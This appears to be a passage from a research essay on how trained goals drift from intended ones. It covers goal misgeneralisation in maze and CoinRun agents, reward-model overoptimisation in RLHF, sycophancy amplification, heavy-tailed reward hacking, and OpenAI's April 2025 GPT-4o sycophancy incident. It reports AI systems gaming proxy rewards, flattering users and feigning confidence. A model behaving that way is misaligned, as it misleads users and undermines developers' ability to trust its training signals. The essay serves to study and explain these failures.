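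*I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, a forum discussion of the essay, includes the objection that if sharing the world with more people whose values differ from ours were bad for us, population growth would be too, yet we probably gain from trade and innovation in a world of eight billion people. Another participant replied that everyday life involves few extreme choices. Almost nobody wants to remove the oxygen from the air, and most people care somewhat about each other, so a population of sociopaths would be much worse to live in. The gains from trade show that people with different values can cooperate when none of them can overrule the rest, but Carlsmith's imaginary ruler could overrule everyone and would have no need to trade.

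### Whether evolved values deserve preserving

*Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines evolutionary debunking arguments, which hold that evolution gives us reason to doubt our present values. Worries about drift usually assume that those values are worth keeping. Suppose a woman believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that someone gave her a pill designed to produce this belief. The belief may still be true, but she has lost her reason for holding it. Debunking arguments treat natural selection like the pill. Selection favoured values that promoted reproduction, and there is no obvious reason why those values should also be correct.

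Some of these arguments concern particular values, such as the desire for retribution or the preference for our own species, while others concern all moral values. The broadest version would also undermine any standard we might use to correct our values, but Dale and Saad consider the broad arguments the least plausible. They suggest that when an argument would overturn much of what we believe, it may be more reasonable to reject the argument than to give up the beliefs.

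Hanson wants norms to be adaptive because that helps a culture last. Proponents of debunking arguments can agree that it does, but add that lasting does not make a culture's values right. The forum post *Grounding value learning in evolutionary psychology* proposes using evolutionary theory to define human values and, ideally, to explain when people are mistaken about them, for example in conditions unlike those in which the values evolved. That would make evolution the standard for correcting values, whereas debunkers regard it as a source of error.

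Dale and Saad are mainly concerned with AI systems that change their values in response to debunking arguments. They recommend that such systems err towards changing too little, because people may be able to correct a missed improvement later, while a wrong change in a powerful system could be catastrophic. They propose a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks that could act only if a large share of its members agreed. In their example, three copies of GPT-4, a language model from 2023, play a utilitarian, a defender of moral rules and a defender of common sense. The researchers would give the parliament invented evidence of a debunking evolutionary origin for the belief that early death is bad. The members would then vote on whether to kill an imaginary person for a slightly larger budget, and if the decision had to be unanimous, one refusal would prevent the killing.

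Such a parliament is safer than a single system only if no single argument misleads all its members. Three copies of one model might share a weakness even after training in different roles. Dale and Saad also acknowledge that the approach suits only situations where waiting is safe, which rules out motorway driving and combat. The approach would offer little protection against the drift Hanson describes, because human norms can keep changing while the parliament does nothing.

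## Reinforcement-learning agents given a choice of goals

Researchers can train a small agent repeatedly, changing one part of its training each time, and then offer each resulting agent options that its training never contained. Such an experiment would be impossible with a human society, but some of these agents take less than an hour to train.

A program that learned to fetch cheese in mazes can fail in two ways when the mazes change. It might bump into walls because it can no longer navigate them, or it might run without a mistake to the corner where the cheese used to be. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) use the term goal misgeneralisation only for the second kind of failure. They consider it more dangerous because an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, whereas a capable one can use its abilities to bring about very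 bad outcomes.

To tell the two failures apart, Langosco and colleagues use an agent's path to compare the probability that it is heading for some goal with the probability that it is following a rule without any goal. In a small grid world, the probability of the goal-directed explanation was 0.9999 for an agent that went to the goal's old position and 0.07 for an agent that got stuck when it started from a new square. The calculation soon becomes infeasible in larger environments, so researchers usually have to judge from the agent's behaviour.

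### A coin at the end of every level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game for measuring how well agents cope with levels they have not seen. The character starts on the far left and must get past obstacles to reach a coin on the far right, the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent trained the same way that got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent therefore probably picked up most of its coins because they lay in its way.

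The agents had learned to run right, which is slightly different from running to the end. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward had learned a different proxy from the part that chooses actions, since its estimates were highest just before the wall, where the coin used to be.

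This drift was easy to prevent. When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents went for the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough. Agents trained this way also found coins elsewhere.

In the original levels, an agent trained to get the coin and one trained to reach the end would behave identically. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call this goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviour is best for both in every situation available for training. Friedl and colleagues prove that training in such an environment might produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal in new situations, even if every reward was correct. The proof assumes that the best behaviour for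 the two goals is very different elsewhere, and that training might produce any agent that does as well as possible in the training environment.

The proof does not establish how likely this is. Real training favours some goals over others, and Langosco and colleagues expect it to favour proxies that are simpler than the target or give more frequent feedback. In one of their mazes, agents earned reward for opening chests and needed a key for each one. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

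### Whether training history predicts preferences

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict an agent's choices in unseen mazes from its training history alone. The agents saw images of random 8-by-8 mazes and moved through them. In each stage of training, the goal was an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. An agent gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 points for each step that did not reach it. Each stage lasted three million steps. Some agents trained for one stage and others for two, usually with a different goal in the second. Of the 298 agents, 190 also trained with a distractor, an extra object that brought no reward.

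Brown and Young tested the agents by putting two objects in a maze. They combined four colours and six shapes into 24 objects, which gives 276 possible pairs, and ran each agent through 100 mazes per pair. They recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. One colour and two shapes had never belonged to a goal in training.

Agents trained without distractors had never been rewarded for choosing one object over another, so their choices could have been inconsistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating, and assumed that a larger difference in scores makes the choice more predictable. They fitted the scores to three-quarters of an agent's pairings and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of cases.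 Training had still produced a fairly consistent ranking of the objects.

Shape usually counted for more than colour in these rankings. Crosses had the strongest effect and black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. But the relative influence of shape and colour depended on the training goal. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, whereas one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had little preference for diamonds.

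Early goals also persisted and could hinder later ones. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither had brought any reward in the second stage. If an agent had first trained on a red diamond, later training on a red cross mainly strengthened its preference for red, and it came to value crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. A rat that already expects food when it hears a sound learns little about a light that later appears together with the sound.

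### Latent policy gradients

To explain these results, Brown and Young built a model they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten hidden variables, one for each colour and shape, and simulates how training would change these variables.

The model treats an object's value as the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. If an agent has a choice between objects *a* and *b*, with values *v*ₐ and *v*ᵦ, the probability that it reaches *a* is

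P(*a*) = exp(*v*ₐ) / (exp(*v*ₐ) + exp(*v*ᵦ) + 1)

The 1 stands for reaching neither object, which has a value of zero.

The simulated training then raises the goal's value. Real agents are not perfect, so the objective includes a small bonus for random behaviour, weighted by *τ*. The reward and the bonus balance when the goal's value reaches 1/*τ*. Brown and Young estimate *τ* at 0.698, so training stops at a value of 1.43. By the formula above, an agent with that value reaches its goal 81% of the time when there is no second object.

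Raising the value of a red cross also affects other objects. In a stage without distractors, the value of any object or feature *x* changes as follows:

change in value of *x* = (1/*τ* − *v*) × *K*(*x*, *g*) / *K*(*g*, *g*)

Here *g* is the goal, *v* is its value before the stage, and *K* measures how similar two things are for the purposes of training. The value of *x* rises almost as much as the goal's if *x* closely resembles the goal, and falls if their similarity is negative. A second stage starts from the values produced by the first.

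The similarities come from a table of 55 adjustable numbers that link the hidden variables to the colours and shapes. Adding *τ* and a common starting value gives 57 numbers for all 298 agents. Brown and Young adjusted them until the model's predicted choices were as close as possible to the observed ones.

With the fitted numbers, it is possible to work out what the model predicts for two agents that finish their training on the same goal. The first agent trains only on a red cross. Before training, red has a value of −1.11 and the cross shape −0.27, which makes −1.38 for the whole object. Training must therefore add 2.82 to reach 1.43. The similarity of red to itself is 4.516, that of the cross shape to itself is 8.882, and that between the two is −0.414. This gives

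*K*(*g*, *g*) = 4.516 + 8.882 − 2 × 0.414 = 12.57

The cross shape receives (8.882 − 0.414) / 12.57, or 67%, of the increase, and red receives the remaining 33%.

The other agent trains on a red diamond before it trains on the red cross. After the red diamond, red already has a value of 0.67 and the cross shape has fallen to −0.71, so the red cross starts at −0.04. Training only has to add 1.47 this time. The cross shape again receives 67% of the increase, but the increase is about half as large and the shape starts from a lower value.

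| | Before training | After red cross only | After red diamond, then red cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | −1.11 | −0.19 | 1.15 |
| Cross | −0.27 | 1.63 | 0.28 |
| Blue | −0.92 | −1.05 | −1.07 |
| Ring | −0.92 | −1.15 | −1.31 |
| **Red cross** | −1.38 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| **Blue cross** | −1.19 | 0.57 | −0.79 |
| **Red ring** | −2.03 | −1.34 | −0.16 |

The two agents now value the red cross equally, so an observer who watched only the end of training could not tell them apart. Suppose each enters a maze with a blue cross and a red ring, neither of which was ever its goal. The model predicts that the first agent will reach the blue cross 58% of the time and the red ring 9% of the time. For the agent with the longer history, it predicts 20% for the blue cross and 37% for the red ring. In the remaining cases, they reach neither. This calculation illustrates the model and does not test it, but Brown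 and Young observed the same shift from crosses towards red in their agents.

### How accurate the predictions are

With near-ties excluded, the fitted model correctly identified the preferred object in 87.71% of pairings. The figure fell to 79.03% when Brown and Young ignored the episodes in which an agent reached neither object and rescaled the rest. The lower figure is fairer to compare with the 89.73% from the scores. Someone who has watched an agent make three-quarters of its choices can predict the rest with about 90% accuracy, compared with about 79% for someone who knows only its training history.

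These accuracies come from the same agents that Brown and Young used to fit the model. The model had little risk of overfitting, with only 57 parameters for some 82,000 observations, and its prediction error was almost the same for agents left out of the fitting. A model fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted the choices of agents with two, with about half the error of assigning every outcome equal probability.

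Ignoring everything before the last stage lowered the model's score from 87.71% to 77.28%, so history matters. Its order seems to matter less, because a version that treated both stages as simultaneous scored 87.10%. But Brown and Young found strong effects of order when two goals shared a colour or shape, and they suspect that their model does not fully capture them.

Drift in these agents is largely predictable, but only for someone who has already tested many similar agents. Brown and Young left some agents out when fitting their model, but the remaining agents had still faced all 24 objects. The model could therefore predict the effect of a new training history. Nobody tested whether it could predict the response to a shape that no agent had seen, which is the harder problem faced by the aliens who had to predict ice cream.

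Another limitation is that Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so they could not measure how much its preferences would vary if they repeated the same training. An earlier experiment suggests that the variation can be large. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line, then offered them a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agents chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour seemed to matter more than shape, the reverse of Brown and Young's usual result.

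*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) examined this result with more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. The researchers repeated the training 100 times, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's initial weights and the mazes it trains on. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

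The likely explanation lies in how computers store images, as separate brightness values for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in both red and green. An agent that had learned to find the yellow line by its green component would also notice a green line, but an agent that relied on the red component would hardly see it. Both methods worked equally well in training, and which one an agent learned depended on chance. This explanation is incomplete, because in mazes with a black background, an agent's preference between a green and a red line accounted for only 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line.

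Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found rare exceptions. Of 512 agents trained on a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. A developer who trained only a handful of agents would probably have missed it. Brown and Young argue that their many overlapping training histories partly make up for the lack of repeated runs. These histories help identify general patterns, but a prediction about a single agent can still fail because of its random seed.

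### Training on the situations where a proxy fails

Researchers were able to fix CoinRun by placing the coins randomly because they already knew that agents might confuse the coin with the end of the level. Designers usually don't know which proxy an agent will learn, so they might hope that a sufficiently varied training environment will include some situations where the proxy fails. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why such variety may not be enough in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*.

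Ordinary training maximises the average reward only imperfectly. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 999 of 1,000 mazes. One agent always runs to the corner, and another looks for the cheese but takes slightly longer than necessary. In the table, regret is the best possible score in a maze, which is always 1, minus the agent's score.

| Agent | Score in the 999 usual mazes | Score in the unusual maze | Average score | Highest regret |
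|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.999 | 1 |
| Looks for the cheese, slightly slowly | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The agent with the wrong goal has the better average score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that, when scores lie between 0 and 1, an agent that pursues the proxy everywhere can count as successfully trained if the share of mazes that expose the proxy is no larger than the margin by which training falls short of the best average score. For the gull chicks that preferred a red rod, the share of revealing situations was zero.

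Minimax-regret training instead evaluates an agent by its highest regret. An adversary, another part of the training program, looks for mazes in which the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on them. If the agent ignores cheese outside the corner, the adversary will choose mazes with cheese there, so this rare situation becomes common until the agent handles it. The designer does not need to know the proxy in advance. Searching for high regret also works better than searching for low scores, which might lead the adversary to choose mazes where walls cut off the cheese. The agent would learn nothing from these mazes, and its regret in them is zero because no agent could have done better.

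The main theorem is that if an agent's highest regret in any maze is within some margin of the lowest achievable, its average score on any mix of mazes it later meets is within the same margin of the best possible. This follows because an agent that can see the whole maze could in principle act perfectly in each one, so the highest regret can be as low as zero. If an agent's highest regret is at most 0.01, its average regret over any mix of mazes is also at most 0.01.

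This guarantee covers only mazes the adversary could have chosen, and it assumes the reward is correct in all of them. The theorem gives no protection in situations the designers never imagined, or in which they would reward the wrong behaviour. The guarantee also becomes weaker if the adversary misses the worst mazes or the agent cannot see everything relevant.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three environments: a maze where the cheese usually lay in the corner, a maze where it usually lay on a dish, and a version of the task with keys and chests. They varied the share of training mazes that exposed the proxy from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until that share reached about 10% in the corner and chest environments, and about 1% in the dish environment. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun therefore does not apply to every environment.

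The regret-based methods usually needed far fewer such mazes. In the corner environment, all of them worked when 1% of the mazes were of this kind. The most advanced version, which also made edited copies of difficult mazes, worked in all three environments when the share was one in 100,000, but only if the researchers gave it the exact best possible score for every maze. They could calculate these scores because the mazes were small, but in most real tasks nobody knows the best possible score.

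Without that help, the program estimated the best possible score in a maze from the highest score an agent had achieved there. This failed in the chest environment. Mazes with ten keys and three chests exposed the proxy, but agents rarely did well in them by chance, so the program underestimated the best possible score and estimated little regret. The version that edited mazes did worse in this environment than ordinary training. The methods also failed when mazes that exposed the proxy were so rare that the adversary hardly ever found one. If the adversary could create such mazes by moving the cheese, it could succeed even when the original training set contained none.

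### What small mazes leave out

The agents in these experiments face new objects and new arrangements but never gain new abilities. Brown and Young's agents have the same four moves in the test as in training. They cannot build a better object than the ones on offer, and nothing makes them search harder for one. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the part of the argument that concerns much more powerful agents, whose options go far beyond those in training.

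The goals are also unusually simple. A red cross is a colour and a shape, and a model that adds the values of the two describes it reasonably well. It is less clear what the parts of a goal such as honesty would be, or whether their values would add up. Brown and Young used one kind of network and one training algorithm, and they think the importance of shape reflects how such networks process images. They are interested in successive stages because language models also go through several kinds of training, but they have not tested their method on a language model.

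Like the Siberian foxes, maze agents don't know what the process that shapes them rewards, so none of them runs to the red cross to get a better chance at the blue one after training ends. A model fitted to such agents can't represent that motive, and a search for mazes with high regret would reveal it only if the agent mistook one of those mazes for the real world.

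## Language models optimised against a model of human approval

A programmer could write down the maze agents' reward, such as one point for reaching a red cross, but nobody can write a formula for good medical advice or a good wedding speech. Chatbot developers therefore show people pairs of answers, ask which they prefer, and train a reward model to predict these choices. They then train the chatbot to earn high scores from the reward model. Researchers call this process reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The target is an answer that serves the person who asked, but the chatbot is trained on the reward model's score, which is a proxy for human approval, itself a proxy for the target.

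### From comparisons to a reward

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to many different answers. Before RLHF begins, developers have already trained it to predict text and to imitate good answers. They now collect comparisons of its answers and fit the reward model, usually with a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

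probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)))

Here *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ are the scores of the two answers. The formula predicts that 73% of people will prefer A if it scores one point more than B, and 88% if it scores two points more. Gradient descent adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

The comparisons don't fully determine the scores, since adding five points to every answer to a given prompt would change none of the predictions. A feature that merely accompanies good answers, such as length, can explain the choices as well as quality does. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) add in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still train different chatbots, because training responds to the size of the score differences as well as the ranking.

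Developers can use the scores in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the model writes *n* answers and the program returns the one with the highest score, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. It usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and maximises

average score − *λ* × distance from the starting model

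where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. With the usual measure of distance, the best possible solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(score/*λ*) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this solution to explain why chatbots often become more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with a user's false belief instead of correcting it. Suppose 30% of the starting model's answers endorse a false belief, and the reward model scores those answers one point higher than corrections. With *λ* = 1, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of exp(1), or about 2.7, which brings the share of agreeing answers to 54%. Halving *λ* raises that share to 76%, and halving *λ* again raises it to 96%. A small, consistent bias in the scores therefore makes an existing tendency dominant. If the starting model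 never endorsed the belief, the same bias would have no effect.

The bias can come from people who prefer to hear that they are right. In experiments with several models and datasets, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often scored agreement above correction, and that this gap predicted the direction in which optimisation moved the answers. They also show that even if corrections score higher on average, strong enough optimisation can move answers towards agreement when a few agreeing answers have extremely high scores.

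### Measuring the distance

The usual measure of how far a model has moved is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If *P*(*y*) is the probability that the optimised model gives answer *y*, and *Q*(*y*) is the probability that the starting model gives it, then

KL = sum over all answers of *P*(*y*) × log(*P*(*y*) / *Q*(*y*))

With natural logarithms, the distance a model has moved from its starting model is measured in nats. The distance is zero if the model gives every answer as often as the starting model did, and log 100, or about 4.6 nats, if it always gives an answer that the starting model gave once in a hundred times.

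For best-of-*n* sampling, researchers can estimate the distance without running the model. Rank all possible answers from worst to best and let *u* be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given one. Taking the best of *n* multiplies the probability of that answer by *nu*ⁿ⁻¹. The average logarithm of this factor, over the answers that win, is

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

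This gives 1.40 nats for the best of 10 answers and 5.91 for the best of 1,000. Because the distance grows with the logarithm of *n*, sampling ten times as many answers adds only about 2.3 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is an upper limit rather than an exact value. If a model has only two possible answers, each with probability ½, the best of 1,000 samples is almost always the better answer, and the true distance is log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula is nearly exact when each answer is so improbable that the *n* samples rarely include the same one twice. Long answers usually meet this condition.

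### The rise and fall of the gold score

Testing whether optimisation eventually makes answers worse would require human judgements at every stage, and a great many of them to detect small effects. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the founding experiment on this question, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided this expense by using a reward model instead of people. They treated the scores of this "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights), as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90% of the labels to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold model's scores for the results.

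The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and later fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves describe the gold score:

best of *n*: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

The starting model has a score of zero. The constant *α* describes the initial gain, and *β* describes how quickly the gain wears off. Both constants depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods.

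The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), where its slope, *α* − 2*βd*, is zero. With the illustrative values *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, the peak is at *d* = 2. This is a distance of 4 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 147 answers.

| Answers sampled | KL divergence (nats) | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
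| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten answers, and the decline after the peak is slow. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log *d* = *α*/*β* − 1. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.5, the peak is at *d* = 2.72, or 7.4 nats, with a gold score of 1.36. In the real experiments, reinforcement learning also moved further from the starting model before peaking, and it peaked at a higher gold score.

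The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still fitted when they sampled up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller *β*, so gold scores fell more slowly during optimisation against them. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. The larger model therefore did not exploit the proxy's errors sooner, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

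Individual results vary widely around the averages. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer the proxy scored highest out of 10 was a sponge. Out of 100, it was a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher than the sponge and the gold model much lower. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. Few people would agree, so the gold model is also an imperfect stand-in for human judgement.

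Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to an extremal Goodhart effect, in which optimisation leads to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. Independent, normally distributed errors cannot explain the fall, because searching harder always led to a better choice in the selection example.

If answers unlike the training data are the problem, developers can collect new comparisons on the optimised model's own answers, retrain the reward model, and continue. If they do this *k* times at equal intervals, and *α* and *β* stay the same each time, the final gold score is higher by *βd* log *k*. In the reinforcement learning example, four rounds would raise it from 1.36 to 3.24 at the same total distance. The calculation cannot hold for very many rounds, because each would cover only a short distance, where the formula is unreliable. But it shows why breeders and AI developers both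 benefit from checking their results along the way.

Some later methods, such as direct preference optimisation, omit the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but the same decline occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score and found that the curve used for reinforcement learning fitted these verdicts with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

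### Heavy tails and the limits of a penalty

The penalty on distance is meant to keep a model close to answers that the reward model can score accurately. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, it worked no better than stopping training early. At any given distance, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their training settings. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that under some conditions the penalty can fail to protect the target at all.

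One analysis treats the score as true usefulness plus error. The error has a heavy tail if the probability that it exceeds *x* shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of *x*. With a heavy-tailed error, a model can raise its average score without limit while barely changing its original behaviour. It almost always gives its usual answers, but very rarely gives one whose error greatly inflates its score.

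Suppose the error exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*³ in a heavy-tailed case and exp(−*x*) in a light-tailed case. In every row of the table, the rare answers raise the average score by at least 10.

| Error of the rare answers | How often the model gives them | Distance with the heavy tail (nats) | Distance with the light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| Above 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | 10.0 |
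| Above 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the distance shrinks towards zero, so even a severe penalty would have little effect on such a model. Yet its answers are no more useful than those of the model it started from. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic, although the model in this example has not become worse. With the light tail, the same gain always requires a distance of about 10 nats. If the error is also independent of usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, the answers keep getting more useful as the penalty is relaxed.

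The theorem shows that such models exist, but training might not find them. To check whether real reward models have heavy tails, the researchers scored tens of thousands of texts with two open reward models. Most of the score distributions looked close to normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. If a chatbot used the best one they found in 1% of its answers, it would diverge from the original model by more than 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. These results are reassuring, but no search can cover all possible texts, and later reward models may differ.

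Light-tailed, independent errors should not make the gold score fall, yet it does. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent. In one of their examples, the reward model scores exceptionally good and bad answers exactly but makes large random errors on ordinary ones. The harder someone searches for a high-scoring answer, the more likely they are to pick an ordinary one with a large positive error. The errors average zero at every level of quality, so a simple check for bias would not detect the problem.

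Developers can rule out the catastrophic case by capping the score, but a cap can introduce its own error. If a trading program's reward is capped for both profits and losses, then once it reaches the loss limit, losing everything does not lower its reward any further.

### Current reward models and attempts to correct them

Reward models have improved since 2022, but their preferences still differ from those of a careful judge. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five of them, including the one that then led a standard ranking. To test for length bias, they had each model compare a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem with either a short or a long correct answer. An older model preferred the long correct answers but did no better than chance on the short ones. Several newer models showed the opposite bias, choosing the wrong answer more often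 when the correct one was long. Their developers had selected training data to remove the old preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

All five models also scored confident wrong answers higher than hesitant wrong ones. When a correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. A chatbot trained on such scores would learn to sound confident whether or not it was right.

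Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases without retraining. A reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers. They averaged the lists for hesitant answers, subtracted the average for direct ones, and removed the resulting direction from each answer's representation before the model scored it. This reduced the biases about length, uncertainty and the order of answers, with no significant loss of accuracy on a general test. It did not work well for sycophancy or for some reward models' preference for the style of particular language models, probably because these biases depend on context in more complicated ways.

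Correcting one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, against a leading reward model and subtracted points for every hundred tokens in an answer. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open factual questions correctly. Its results on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift. Length and confidence had both been ways to raise the score, and once the penalty made length less rewarding, training made more use of confidence.

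The usual tests would miss this because they apply the corrected reward model to a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, a bias that moves elsewhere and a harmful overcorrection can all produce identical results on such a set, even if the testers know the true value of every answer in it. The differences appear only in the answers the chatbot gives after training on the corrected scores. None of the 30 published works they examined on correcting reward models reported enough evidence to certify success, though the corrections may still have worked. They recommend optimising against the corrected model and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy together.

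Developers can also average several reward models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that this makes training less sensitive to the errors of any one model. But reward models trained on the judgements of people who enjoy agreement will probably all score agreement too highly, and averaging cannot remove a shared error. Shapira and colleagues instead propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its starting level. This requires a way to detect when a user's belief is false.

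Other measures limit how hard training optimises. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a diagnostic that lets developers stop a run when reward hacking appears, and argues that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model also restricts useful improvement. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that developers need both kinds of measure, because gentler optimisation does not repair an unreliable score and even a better score fails if training optimises it hard enough. Developers still need to ask people again after using these measures, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises testing the finished system on human judgements that were not used in training.

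### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the release on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday considered the behaviour unacceptable. That night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

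OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company trained the update using reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including whether answers were correct, helpful and safe. The weights on these signals shaped the result. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI believes that these changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

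Several tests could have caught the problem before release.

| Test | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly malicious use and high-risk questions | Did not block the release |
| Trial with a small share of users | Thumbs up or down, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like the model |
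| Hands-on testing by experts | General impression | Some found the behaviour slightly off |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its published guidelines for the model discouraged it, but none of the tests required for release measured it. The expert testers did not name sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' unease and released the update.

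The trial with users was a weaker check than it appeared, because it measured approval partly through the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had just become part of the reward. If people press thumbs-up for agreeable answers, training makes the model more agreeable and its ratings in the trial rise, so those ratings can't reveal the error in the reward.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and would give more to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy in its release process and to treat behavioural problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, invite volunteers to try some updates early, and announce even small changes along with their known limitations. Long-term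 satisfaction is still a proxy, though it should be harder to raise with flattery that people come to regret.

The episode resembles the far side of the gold-score curve, where the measure being optimised looks good while the answers get worse. But Gao and colleagues held each reward model fixed and varied how far the language model moved, whereas OpenAI changed the reward. The update may therefore have moved GPT-4o onto a different curve instead of further along the old one. OpenAI published neither the reward scores nor the KL divergence, so outsiders cannot place the update on any curve. The 2022 experiment also treated its gold model as correct by definition, which left out the error that mattered most here, in which a real person sincerely gives a thumbs-up to an answer that serves them badly.

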